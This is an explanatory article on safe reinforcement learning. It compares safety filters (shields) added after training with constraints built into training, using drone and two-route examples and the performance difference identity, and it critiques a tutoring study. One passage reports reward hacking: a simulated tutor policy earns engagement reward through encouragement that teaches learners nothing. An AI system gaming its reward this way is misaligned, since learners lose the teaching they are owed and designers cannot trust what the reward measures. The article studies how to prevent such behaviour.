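# Filtering a Policy's Outputs after Training versus Constraining It during Training: Safety and Reward

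## What are the two ways of preventing an unwanted behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The system may learn behaviour that its designers do not want. For example, a delivery drone may learn that the quickest route passes dangerously close to a building. Designers can prevent such behaviour in two ways. They can leave the learning as it is and add a filter, which is separate software that checks each action before the drone carries it out and blocks forbidden ones. Or they can build the restriction into training, so that the drone learns a different route. Both methods can keep the drone clear of the building, but the drone learns different behaviour under each and often earns a different amount of reward afterwards.

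### States, actions and reward

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) introduces the field with the example of a delivery drone in a city. The city is a grid of cells, some of which hold buildings. The drone's current cell is the *state*. In each state the drone takes an *action* by heading north, east, south or west. Wind makes the outcome uncertain. From one cell beside a building, for example, heading north takes the drone to the next free cell with probability p and into the building with probability 1 − p. After each action the drone receives a number, the *reward*, which is positive for a delivery and slightly negative for every step on the way.

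A *Markov decision process* describes such a problem mathematically. It lists the states, the actions, the reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the drone reached that state.

A *policy*, written π, is the rule that training produces: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one flight, usually with later rewards discounted. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how quickly rewards lose weight with time. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full if it comes at once and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. The expected return of a policy is

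J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E stands for the average over the chances of wind and policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J(π).

### A limit on the average and a ban on every run

That objective does not rule out collisions. A designer can subtract reward for each one, but the size of the penalty then determines how many collisions a fast delivery is worth. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, point out that such penalty weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the policy respects any particular limit.

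A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the two concerns apart. It adds a second signal, the *cost*, which counts unwanted behaviour: say 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The cost has its own expected total, J_c(π), and the problem becomes

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose that the short route earns an average return of 10 and ends in a collision on 5% of flights, while the long route earns 8 and never ends in a collision. If the cost is undiscounted and its limit d is 0.01, or one collision in a hundred flights, the drone can take the short route on at most one flight in five, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Its average return is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 8 = 8.4, which is higher than the 8 it would earn by always taking the long route, so the best permitted policy is a random mixture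 of the two. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) with showing that any finite problem of this kind has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise.

The limit has lowered the best achievable return from 10 to 8.4. This difference of 1.6 is the *return lost to the constraint*, defined as the return of the best unconstrained policy minus that of the best policy that obeys the constraint. Any method that enforces the limit loses at least this much, whether it works during training or afterwards. A tighter limit usually increases the loss. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' simulations, a drone trained under a complete ban on collision risk flew all the way round a building and ended with less reward than drones trained with a permitted risk of 3% or 5%.

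A limit on the average cost allows collisions as long as they are rare, which is too weak for some harms. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two stricter forms. One caps the total cost of each episode instead of the average. The other caps the cost at every time step, which *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls a state-wise constraint. If the cost counted minutes flown over houses, the average limit might allow a mean of two minutes per flight, the episode limit two minutes on any one flight, and a state-wise ban none at any moment. Kushwaha and colleagues give the force limits of robots as a case for the strictest form, because exceeding such a limit once can ruin the hardware.

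The average limit is equivalent to the ban in one case, when the cost is never negative and d is zero. The average can then satisfy the limit only if the cost is zero on practically every run. In the example above, this leaves only the long route, and the reward lost to the constraint rises to 2.

### How a filter chooses what to block

A filter sorts the actions available in the current state into allowed and forbidden ones. To do this well, it must account for later consequences, because an action can be harmless in itself and still make harm unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge. Another example in the paper is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in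 each second. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres, so the filter keeps it closed at any level above 93.

Filters of this type are called *shields*, and designers compute them from a formal safety specification and a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the system takes that action now and then acts as safely as it can. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. With δ = 0, the shield enforces a strict ban, provided that the model is right and a safe action exists. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

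A filter with a threshold above zero can restrict a policy differently from a constrained process whose limit d is the same number. Könighofer and colleagues describe a small problem in which the chance of a bad outcome within four steps must not exceed 0.1. A policy meets this limit if it takes a certain risky action at most once. At each step, however, the shield checks only whether cautious behaviour from that point on would keep the risk low enough. It always would, so the shield permits the risky action every time, and a policy that takes it every time breaks the limit. Comparing the returns of a filtered and a constrained system is therefore fair only if both end up equally safe.

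### What a filter does with a forbidden action

A filter that blocks an action needs a *fallback rule* for what happens instead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts filters into three types by how they change the action: masking, replacement and projection. Suppose the drone is in a cell beside a building, where its policy gives north a probability of 0.7, east 0.2 and west 0.1. The drone can also hover, and the filter forbids north.

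*Action masking* sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. For an allowed action a in state s, the new probability is

π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s), summed over all allowed actions b.

East rises to about 0.67 and west to 0.33. The implied fallback rule is to redraw from the same policy until an allowed action comes up. This rule fails where the policy gives all its probability to forbidden actions, because the probabilities of the allowed actions then sum to zero.

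*Replacement* lets the policy choose first and swaps a forbidden choice for another action. If the substitute is always hovering, the drone in this cell hovers 70% of the time. If the substitute is a random allowed action, that 70% is split evenly among east, south, west and hovering, so the drone sometimes flies south, which its policy never does here. Pranger and Könighofer also mention substituting the safest available action, or the allowed action with the highest *Q-value*, the learned estimate of the return that follows an action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the system rank its preferred actions and the shield take the first safe one.

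*Projection* executes the allowed action nearest to the one the policy chose. It suits numerical actions such as speed, but separate options may have no sensible measure of distance between them. If the policy chooses 10 metres per second towards a wall and the filter permits at most 4, the drone flies at 4. Projection moves all the blocked probability to the edge of the allowed range, so the drone will often fly at exactly 4.

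These details matter for reward. The three types can enforce the same ban equally well and still send the drone to different places.

### Four arrangements

Two questions separate the possible set-ups: does the constraint affect what the policy learns, and does anything enforce it when the system runs?

| | Nothing enforces the constraint at run time | A filter enforces the constraint at run time |
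|---|---|---|
| **The constraint does not affect learning** | No safeguard | Post-hoc filter |
| **The constraint affects learning** | Constrained objective | Filter in the loop |

With *no safeguard*, the drone learns the short route and flies it.

Engineers add a *post-hoc filter* after training, without changing the training itself. The drone still heads for the narrow gap until the filter stops it. *MC-CPO* (2026), a study of tutoring software, uses "post-hoc filtering" in this sense. In addition to any return lost to the constraint itself, such a system may lose more because its policy never adapted to the ban. This extra loss is called the *filtering loss*.

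A *filter in the loop* is active both during and after training. The drone can learn from the consequences of blocked moves, so if hovering at the gap earns nothing, it can learn to go round. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes this as learning in a "filtered" decision process and then running the policy through the same filter at deployment. Much of the research on filters is about this arrangement. Krasowski and colleagues reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation. They mark only one of the 21 general-purpose methods in their comparison as working at deployment alone.

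A *constrained objective* is the problem with the limit d from above, which the training algorithm tries to solve directly. The drone learns to avoid the gap because the gap brings cost, so no filter needs to check it later. Krasowski and colleagues explain that methods of this kind let the system try any action while it learns, so it can behave unsafely during training, and that the finished policy is usually safer but has no formal proof of safety. However, unlike a shield, these methods don't need a model of the environment.

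Engineers can combine these arrangements, for instance by training on a constrained objective and adding a filter at deployment. Masking during training is both a filter, because it removes actions from the choice, and a training-time constraint, because the policy learns only from the results of the remaining actions. In methods that learn Q-values, as Krasowski and colleagues describe, the update for one state considers only the best *allowed* action in the next state. The value of a cell near the gap then reflects what the drone can do from there. Applying the same mask only after training would not change those estimates.

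Papers use the terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" in different ways. For Pranger and Könighofer, a pre-shield masks actions before the policy chooses, and a post-shield corrects the choice afterwards; both can be active during training. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) uses the terms in the same way and derives both shields from the same set of permitted actions. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues distinguish the shields by when they are active. Their pre-shield is already active during learning, and their post-shield acts only at deployment. A "post-shield" may therefore be a filter in the loop in one paper and a post-hoc filter in another, and findings about one are weak evidence about the other.

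### Where the two ideas come from

Constrained decision processes grew out of the control of engineered systems. Altman treated a single controller that has several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, and optimises one while keeping the others within limits. His book became the usual reference, although *Constrained discounted stochastic games* (2021) traces the theory back to earlier work by Derman and Klein.

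Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Roderick Bloem and colleagues first proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning and described two positions for the shield. A "preemptive" shield gives the learner a list of safe actions, in effect creating a new decision process with the unsafe actions removed. A "post-posed" shield sits between the learner and the environment and replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

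They intended both versions for use during and after learning. But they saw a "big advantage" in the post-posed version, because it also works when learning is over and the system follows a fixed policy, which needs no information about the shield. This is the post-hoc filter, which an engineer can add to a finished system without retraining anything. Brorholt and colleagues later pointed out that corrections at deployment interfere with the learned policy and can make it less than optimal.

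## Why does a filter remove the behaviour, leave the policy unchanged and cost reward?

A learned policy depends on *parameters*, the numbers the system uses to compute the probability of each action. A learning algorithm adjusts them repeatedly during training. If the drone heads for the narrow gap and receives more reward than usual, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make that move more likely in that cell. Many algorithms do this by computing a *gradient*, the direction in which to change each parameter to increase the return.

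An engineer adds a post-hoc filter when these adjustments have ended and the parameters are fixed. Each step of a flight then runs as follows:

1. The policy receives the current state and proposes an action, such as heading north into the gap.
2. The filter checks the proposal. It passes on an allowed action unchanged and replaces a forbidden one according to its fallback rule.
3. The drone carries out the resulting action and moves to its next state.
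4. The environment produces a reward, but no algorithm uses it to adjust the parameters. No gradient flows back from the blocked move to the policy.

If the policy proposed north with probability 0.7 before the filter's first intervention, it still does so after the thousandth. Any loss of reward therefore does not shrink with experience, and *MC-CPO*, the tutoring study, describes a "persistent reward gap".

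Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, separate the *virtual policy* π, which is the learned rule, from the *empirical policy* π′, which describes the actions that the system actually carries out. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give a formula for π′ when the filter replaces blocked actions. For an allowed action a in state s, it is

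π′(a|s) = π(a|s) + w(s) μ(a|s),

where w(s) is the probability that π proposes a blocked action and μ(a|s) is the probability that the fallback rule picks a. When hovering replaces north in the cell beside the building, w is 0.7. North has disappeared from π′ but keeps its 0.7 in π.

### What complete removal requires

For a forbidden action, only the term w(s) μ(a|s) remains. It is zero if the fallback rule never picks a forbidden action. Designers have to check that the rule meets this condition, because Wagener and colleagues' filter switches to a backup policy that may take blocked actions.

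The filter must also recognise the unwanted behaviour correctly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the drone's vision system identifies an object correctly. If the model behind the shield lists a harmful state as harmless, the shield gives no protection against it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests this with a simulated car. One filter relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe, and it let some violations through during training. Another filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could reach a safe stop. The researchers counted no violations with this filter in either of their two tasks.

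Every state the system can reach must have at least one allowed action, or the filter will have nothing to replace a blocked action with. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists when this condition fails, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement.

Because of this condition, a filter has to look ahead, as with the valve of the water tank. Könighofer and colleagues search backwards to find the states that leave no safe way out. They start with the unsafe states, which for the drone are the cells that contain buildings. They then add each state from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could carry it into a listed state, and they repeat this until there is nothing left to add. In their city grid, one empty cell joins the list because moving north and moving east could each end in the same building. The filter then blocks any action that might lead to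 a listed state.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* expresses the same idea with sets. Let Ω be the largest set of states in which the system can remain forever without failing. An action is allowed if every state that could follow it lies in Ω. A *perfect filter* leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it is allowed and otherwise replaces it with an allowed one. If the system starts in Ω, every filtered action keeps it there, so the unwanted behaviour never occurs, whatever the policy proposes.

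That argument holds for a good, bad or random policy and doesn't involve reward, so we can't infer from the safety guarantee how much reward the filtered system will get.

A filter that removes the behaviour completely can also block harmless actions. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses a simplified model that does not specify exactly how the environment will respond. It blocks an action if any response consistent with the model could make a violation unavoidable. If the real environment never responds that way, the shield blocks a useful action without making the system safer.

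### The price of the constraint and the filtering loss

The return that a system loses when an engineer adds a filter has two sources. Suppose that training has found the best unconstrained policy. Then

J(unconstrained) − J(filtered) = [J(unconstrained) − J(best allowed)] + [J(best allowed) − J(filtered)],

where "best allowed" is the best policy that obeys the constraint. The difference in the first pair of brackets is the return lost to the constraint, or the *price of the constraint* for short. The other difference is the filtering loss.

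Every method that enforces the constraint loses the reward that the constraint itself makes unattainable, so only the filtering loss is due to filtering. Comparing the same policy with and without its filter measures both losses together, so it overstates how much reward the engineer could have gained by constraining the policy during training instead.

The filtering loss cannot be negative if the filtered system satisfies the constraint, because no such system can earn more reward than the best allowed policy. Researchers rarely know the best allowed policy, so they compare the filtered system with a policy trained under the constraint, which may earn less than the best one. The measured reward gap is the filtering loss minus this shortfall, so if the constrained policy is poorly trained, filtering can appear to lose no reward or even to outperform constrained training.

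### An example with two routes

A system takes two actions and receives a reward only after the second. It first goes left or right. On the left, it can take a forbidden action that gives a reward of 10 or an allowed action that gives 1. On the right, the only action is allowed and gives 6. Rewards are not discounted.

| Policy | First choice | Second choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Left | Forbidden action | 10 |
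| Unconstrained, with post-hoc filter | Left | Allowed action | 1 |
| Best allowed | Right | Allowed action | 6 |

In unconstrained training, the policy learns to go left because left is worth 10 and right is worth 6. After training, the engineer adds a filter that blocks the forbidden action. The policy still goes left, where the only action the filter allows gives a reward of 1. The total loss is 10 − 1 = 9. Of this, 10 − 6 = 4 is due to the constraint itself and 6 − 1 = 5 is the filtering loss.

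The filter never acts at the first choice, because going left is allowed. Even a perfect filter that looks ahead for safety would let the system go left, because the state there offers an allowed action, so the system can always avoid the violation. By the time the filter intervenes, the system can no longer reach the reward of 6 on the right.

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) gives the general explanation that the system acts suboptimally because the environment with the shield differs from the one it trained in. In the example, the policy is optimal if going left leads to a reward of 10. With the filter, going left leads to a reward of 1, but the policy still acts on the old value.

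Small changes to the example shift the loss between its two parts:

| Variant | Filtered return | Best allowed return | Price of the constraint | Filtering loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| The fallback does nothing and earns 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| The allowed action on the left pays 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| The action on the right pays 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

If the fallback rule is to do nothing, the system also misses the reward of 1, and the filtering loss grows by 1. If the allowed action on the left gives a reward of 7, left is the better route even under the ban. The policy still goes left because of the banned action, but this is now the right route, so the filtering loss is zero. In general, if the allowed action on the left gives a reward of x and the fallback rule selects it, the filtering loss is 6 − x when x is below 6 and zero otherwise.

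When the action on the right gives a reward of 9, the filtered system still receives 1 and the total loss is still 9, but 8 of that is now filtering loss. The returns with and without the filter are the same as in the original example, and they cannot show how much reward a constrained policy would have received, because neither system ever takes the action on the right.

Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, studied a physical version of this problem by simulating a small drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to a goal. A fixed controller steered towards the goal, and a filter changed its commands when necessary. The conventional filter allowed a command only if it used up no more than a fifth of the remaining safety margin in one step, and otherwise chose the nearest command that met this rule. The researchers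 measured intervention as the squared difference between the controller's command and the executed one, summed over every step of the flight.

In the flight that the researchers describe in detail, the conventional filter passed on the controller's first command because it was allowed. The drone then flew towards an obstacle and needed large corrections later, with a total intervention of 218.0. The best flight they found by offline search needed only 74.4, so most of the conventional filter's intervention was avoidable.

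Their own filter also looks ahead, but it accounts for future corrections as well as safety. A neural network estimates how much intervention will still be needed from each state. The filter adds the size of the current correction to the resulting change in that estimate and penalises commands with a high sum. At the start of the same flight, it changed the first command even though that command was allowed. The correction had a size of 0.72 and reduced the estimate of later intervention by 0.70, whereas leaving the command alone would have raised the estimate by 2.04. Total intervention for the flight fell to 93.6. Over 100 test flights, the average fell from 200.5 to 101.3 (49.5%), and the new filter intervened less on every flight.

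The experiment confirms that making the smallest correction at each step can add up to far more correction than necessary. It does not show a loss of return, since the drone reached its goal on every flight with either filter. The controller also followed a fixed formula instead of a learned policy.

### The performance difference identity

An exact formula relates the returns of two policies in the same environment. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy behind a filter has the same return as the empirical policy π′ without one, so the formula applies to filtering.

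The formula uses three quantities. V(s) is the expected return from state s under the original policy π. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the system takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better or worse action a is than what π does on average in that state. The *performance difference identity* is then

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A(s,a)],

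where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over the states that π′ visits and the actions that it takes there. Earlier visits count for more in this average: a visit at step t has the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) gives the identity in this form and credits it to Kakade and Langford.

The proof is short. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) sets it out by following one run of π′. At each step, the advantage is the expected value of

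rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

If we multiply this by γᵗ and sum over all steps, each V(sₜ₊₁) cancels against the V of the following step, and only the first, V(s₀), remains. The rewards add up to J(π′) and the remaining term is −J(π), so the sum is the difference between the two returns.

The identity shows where a filter costs reward. Consider a state in which π proposes only allowed actions. The filter changes nothing there, so π′ and π take the same actions with the same probabilities. The average of Q over those actions is V by definition, so the average advantage is zero and the state contributes nothing. Only states in which the filter intervenes contribute. In such a state, the average advantage is

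w(s) × (average Q of the fallback actions − average Q of the blocked actions).

If π proposes north with probability 0.7, north is worth 10 and the fallback action is worth 7, the average advantage is 0.7 × (7 − 10) = −2.1.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) writes the identity as a sum over states and points out that a change of policy cannot lower the return if the average advantage is zero or more in every state. A filter can therefore increase the return of a badly trained policy by blocking its mistakes. But when the unconstrained policy is already optimal, no alternative action has a positive advantage, so each intervention lowers the return or leaves it unchanged.

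In the two-route example, the filtered system first goes left, as the original policy would, so the advantage is 10 − 10 = 0. It then takes the action with reward 1, whereas the original policy would have received 10, so the advantage is 1 − 10 = −9. Without discounting, the advantages in a finite episode are added without the factor 1/(1 − γ), and their sum of −9 matches the fall in return from 10 to 1.

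The discounted version gives a matching result. With γ = 0.9, a reward at the second step counts for nine tenths of its value. The original policy therefore earns 9 and the filtered one 0.9, a difference of −8.1. The state on the left has weight 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the advantage there is still −9. The average advantage is therefore −0.81, and dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives −8.1.

These calculations explain the total loss, because they compare the filtered system with the unconstrained policy. Isolating the filtering loss requires replacing π in the identity with the best allowed policy. Under that policy, the start is worth 6 and the state on the left is worth 1. Going left therefore has an advantage of 1 − 6 = −5, and taking the allowed action on the left has an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0. The whole filtering loss of 5 comes from the first choice, where the filter never intervenes. An engineer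 relying on a log of interventions would look at the state on the left, although the decision that lost the reward came one step earlier.

If the fallback does nothing, its advantage on the left is 0 − 1 = −1. So the filtering loss of 6 consists of 5 for the wrong route and 1 for the poor fallback. A better fallback rule can recover only that last 1.

The identity also explains why a filter can guarantee safety without guaranteeing reward. Wagener and colleagues apply it to cost instead of reward. If there is a safe backup policy, and the filter blocks every action with a higher expected cost than the backup policy would incur from the same state, the average cost advantage is zero or less in every state. The filtered policy is therefore at least as safe as the backup policy. A similar guarantee for reward would require the filter to check each action's effect on reward as well. Their filter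 does not, and they explicitly do not assume that the backup policy earns much reward.

### How the fallback rule changes the loss

A fallback rule affects the loss by determining the reward of the blocked step and the next state, in which the unchanged policy takes over again. If that state is the same as before, the policy proposes the same action and the filter blocks it again.

A fallback action that loses little reward when used once can lose the entire return if it leads back to the same intervention. Suppose the drone waits in front of a gap, where flying through would earn a reward of 10 and end the flight, but the filter replaces this action with hovering, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, hovering once and then flying through would be worth 9, so the advantage of hovering is −1. But the filter also blocks every later attempt, so the drone hovers forever. An average advantage of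 −1 at every step, divided by 1 − γ = 0.1, gives a loss of 10, which is the entire return.

Jin and colleagues observed this in a small grid world. They trained a system to reach a goal by the shortest path, then placed new obstacles across that path. Without a shield, the system hit them. With a shield that replaced every unsafe move with "stop", it stopped in front of an obstacle and never reached the goal. A system retrained with the obstacles in place found the new shortest path, so the task was still feasible.

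In another of their grids, a gate on the learned path stayed closed for the first few steps. The same shield achieved the best possible result, because the system waited at the gate and went through as soon as it opened. The retrained system needed about 1.35 times the optimal number of steps. Jin and colleagues note that going round would be better if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later. Stopping is therefore a good fallback only when the obstacle will soon disappear.

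Replacing a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one has a similar weakness. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports that filters which change a controller's commands as little as possible can make a stable controller less stable. It aims to reduce the effect of undesired equilibria, points other than the goal where the system comes to rest. For example, if a controller steers straight at a goal behind a wall and the filter removes only the forward part of the command, the robot stops because the command has no sideways part. Studies of control systems have also found that a policy trained without regard to the filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes the result as "chattering", a back-and-forth movement that reduces performance.

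The nearest allowed action can be a poor choice even for a single step. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, observe that the usual measure of distance ignores long-term performance, and propose one that gives more weight to changes that affect the Q-value more. Suppose an action consists of two numbers, x and y, the policy chooses x = 0 and y = 0, and moving away from this choice lowers the return by 10x² + y². The filter requires x + y to be at least 1. The nearest allowed action, x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, lowers the return by 2.75. Changing mostly y, with x at about 0.09 and y at about 0.91, also satisfies the filter and lowers the return by only about 0.91. In Lin and Xu's simulations of a drone that had to follow a path and avoid obstacles, their weighted rule remained safe and lost less value than the nearest-action rule.

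A fallback rule that chooses the allowed action with the highest Q-value can choose badly, because the Q-values were learned without the filter. In the two-route example, the learned value of going left is 10, but with the filter it is only 1. The rule can also steer the system away from one forbidden action and straight towards another. Jin and colleagues' shield corrects for this. When it detects a violation ahead, it makes a temporary copy of the Q-values and updates the copy by simulating the next few steps with the shield active. In the grid with the new obstacles, looking one step further ahead was enough for the system to reach the goal, in about 1.06 times the optimal number of steps. The shield needed a model of the environment and more computing time per step, and it did not change the learned Q-values.

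### When filtering is free and when it is expensive

The filtering loss is zero if every action the filtered system takes is optimal under the constraint, even if the filter intervenes often.

In the simplest case, the policy never proposes a forbidden action in the states it visits, so the filter changes nothing. If that policy is optimal without the constraint, the constraint doesn't lower the best achievable reward either. Filtering also loses no reward if the best policy under the ban follows the same route up to the state where the filter blocks an action, and the fallback rule picks the best allowed action there. This happens in the variant where the allowed action on the left gives a reward of 7.

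Problems in which an action affects only its immediate reward, and not the next state, also suit filtering. Earlier choices can't lead to a worse state, so the reward lost to filtering depends entirely on the fallback rule. Masking may still choose a poor action, because a policy that gives almost all its probability to one action provides little information about which of the others is best.

A filter that rarely acts can reduce the average return only slightly, because the filtered drone behaves exactly like the unfiltered one on every flight where the filter doesn't act. If returns lie between 0 and 10 and the filter acts on 1% of flights, the average return can fall by at most 0.1. An engineer can estimate this bound before deployment by running the unfiltered policy in a simulator and counting the flights on which it proposes a forbidden action. If that policy is the best unconstrained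 one, the bound also applies to the filtering loss. The bound is of little use when the forbidden behaviour is the policy's main source of reward, as in the two-route example, where the filter acts in every episode.

Filtering loses a lot of reward when the policy's earlier choices were aimed at a forbidden payoff. The loss is greatest if those choices are hard to undo and different ones would have led to a good allowed alternative. A drone that has used half its battery flying towards a forbidden gap may not have enough left to fly the long way round.

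Being able to turn back does not always help. If a fallback rule returned the system in the two-route example to the start, the policy would go left again and repeat the detour forever. Random actions can break such loops, so Jin and colleagues had their system take one occasionally, though this made its paths slightly longer than necessary.

An overcautious filter adds to the filtering loss because it blocks harmless actions that the best policy obeying the actual constraint could still use. Methods that learn under a filter share this problem. Wagener and colleagues, whose method intervenes during training, prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of any comparison policy. The bound grows with the probability that the filter would override the comparison policy. If the filter would never override it, only the training error remains, because the learner can adapt to the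 interventions. *FAITH* (2026) also reports this ability to adapt as an advantage of training through a filter. No such bound holds for a post-hoc filter. In the two-route example, the filter would never override the best allowed policy, but the filtered system still earns 5 less than that policy.

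## What did the tutoring study that reported a persistent reward gap show?

The phrase "persistent reward gap" comes from *MC-CPO*, in which Oluseyi Olukola and Nick Rahimi of the University of Southern Mississippi compare a post-hoc filter with their own training method. They conclude that training under the constraint "strictly dominates" filtering afterwards. The study reports enough figures to recalculate its two smallest tests, and the recalculated results do not support so broad a conclusion. In the first test, the filter loses reward because a blocked step earns nothing. In the second, which the phrase describes, the filtered policy earns as much as any policy can without the bad action. The study also contains a theorem about filtering whose central claim is correct, but the proof in the main text does not establish that claim.

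### A tutor rewarded for engagement

The study models tutoring software that chooses which concept a learner works on next. The state includes an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the learner's mastery of each concept. The tutor may present a concept only if the learner's mastery of every prerequisite reaches a threshold. For example, a learner who has not mastered algebra gets no calculus exercises. The set of allowed actions grows as the learner makes progress.

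The reward measures engagement but not mastery, so a policy can earn a high return by keeping learners busy without teaching them anything. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a tutor with eight actions, of which encouragement raised engagement the most but taught nothing. A policy trained only on engagement chose encouragement in 25.8% of interactions. When mastery was given half the weight in the reward, the share rose to 32.6%. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system earns its reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

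The MC-CPO study adds three costs to discourage such behaviour. A progress cost counts teaching that improves mastery too little, a demand cost counts work that is too easy, and a decoupling cost counts engagement without learning. The researchers usually set the limit on each cost as a fraction of what the unconstrained policy incurs.

MC-CPO, short for Mastery-Conditioned Constrained Policy Optimization, is also the name of the training method. It enforces the prerequisites with action masking during training. The policy computes a score f(s,a) for each action a in state s, and a *masked softmax* gives each allowed action a probability proportional to exp f(s,a). The mask doesn't limit the three costs, so the method also uses *Lagrange multipliers*, penalty weights that training raises while a cost exceeds its limit.

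### One step: the fallback rule causes the loss

In the smallest test, the tutor makes a single decision between a bad action, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and a good action, which has a reward of 0.6 and no cost. The researchers trained each method for 20,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds and averaged the results over the last 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Return | Learned probability of the bad action |
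|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Post-hoc filter | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| MC-CPO | 0.600 | 0.0004 |

The filter removed every violation without changing the learned policy, whereas MC-CPO changed the policy. Once the multiplier on the cost exceeds 0.4, the bad action's reward minus the penalty is less than 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the good action becomes the better choice.

The policy proposed the good action about once in a thousand episodes, which contributes 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 to the average return. This agrees with the reported filtered return of 0.0005 (standard deviation 0.0006), so the other 999 episodes must have earned nothing. When the filter blocked an action, the fallback rule was therefore in effect to do nothing.

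With action masking, the filtered policy would have earned 0.6, the same as MC-CPO, without retraining. Masking the bad action leaves only the good one, and the recalculation that *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes would raise its probability from 0.001 to 1. A fallback rule that replaces the bad action with the good one would have the same effect.

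The constraint reduces reward by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 under any method. The filtering loss is a further 0.6 if a blocked step earns nothing, and zero if the filter masks the disallowed actions and rescales the remaining probabilities. MC-CPO already computes its probabilities with a masked softmax, so the masking filter would have needed no new technique.

To support their comparison, the researchers ran a statistical test of the difference between 0.600 and 0.0005 and found an effect size of 1,149.60, where 0.8 already counts as large. The value is so high because the returns hardly vary between seeds. The test confirms that the two returns differ, but it doesn't show whether the timing of the constraint or the fallback rule caused the difference. The researchers also varied the reward of the good action between 0.5 and 0.7, and MC-CPO's return changed in proportion. A filter that masks and rescales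 would have earned the same returns.

The reward-hacking index that the study reports for the filtered policy appears to describe the policy before filtering. The index multiplies a policy's relative return by the severity of its violations, and Olukola and Rahimi define it as zero if the policy earns no reward or violates no constraint. The filtered policy had no violations and almost no reward, so its index should be zero. The study instead reports 0.998, the same value as for the unconstrained policy, in a row labelled as coming from training. This value is a reasonable measure of what the policy would do without its filter, but it is misleading next to a violation rate of zero.

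### Five steps: the filter already earns the maximum

The second test extends the episode to five steps and makes learning uncertain, so a good action sometimes fails to increase mastery. The researchers trained for 200,000 episodes per seed and reported a "persistent reward gap" after filtering.

| Method | Return | Share of bad actions | Progress cost | Decoupling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4.768 | 93.2% | 0.069 | 4.637 |
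| Post-hoc filter | 2.941 | 0% | 3.626 | 3.626 |
| MC-CPO | 3.538 | 30.4% | 1.098 | 2.592 |

Suppose that the two actions earn 1 and 0.6 per step, as in the first test, and that the discount factor is again 0.99. A reward of 1 at each of the five steps is then worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 4.901.

A policy that never takes the bad action can earn at most 0.6 × 4.901 = 2.941. The filtered policy earned 2.941 on every seed, so its filtering loss is zero. The whole difference between 2.941 and the maximum of 4.901 comes from the constraint.

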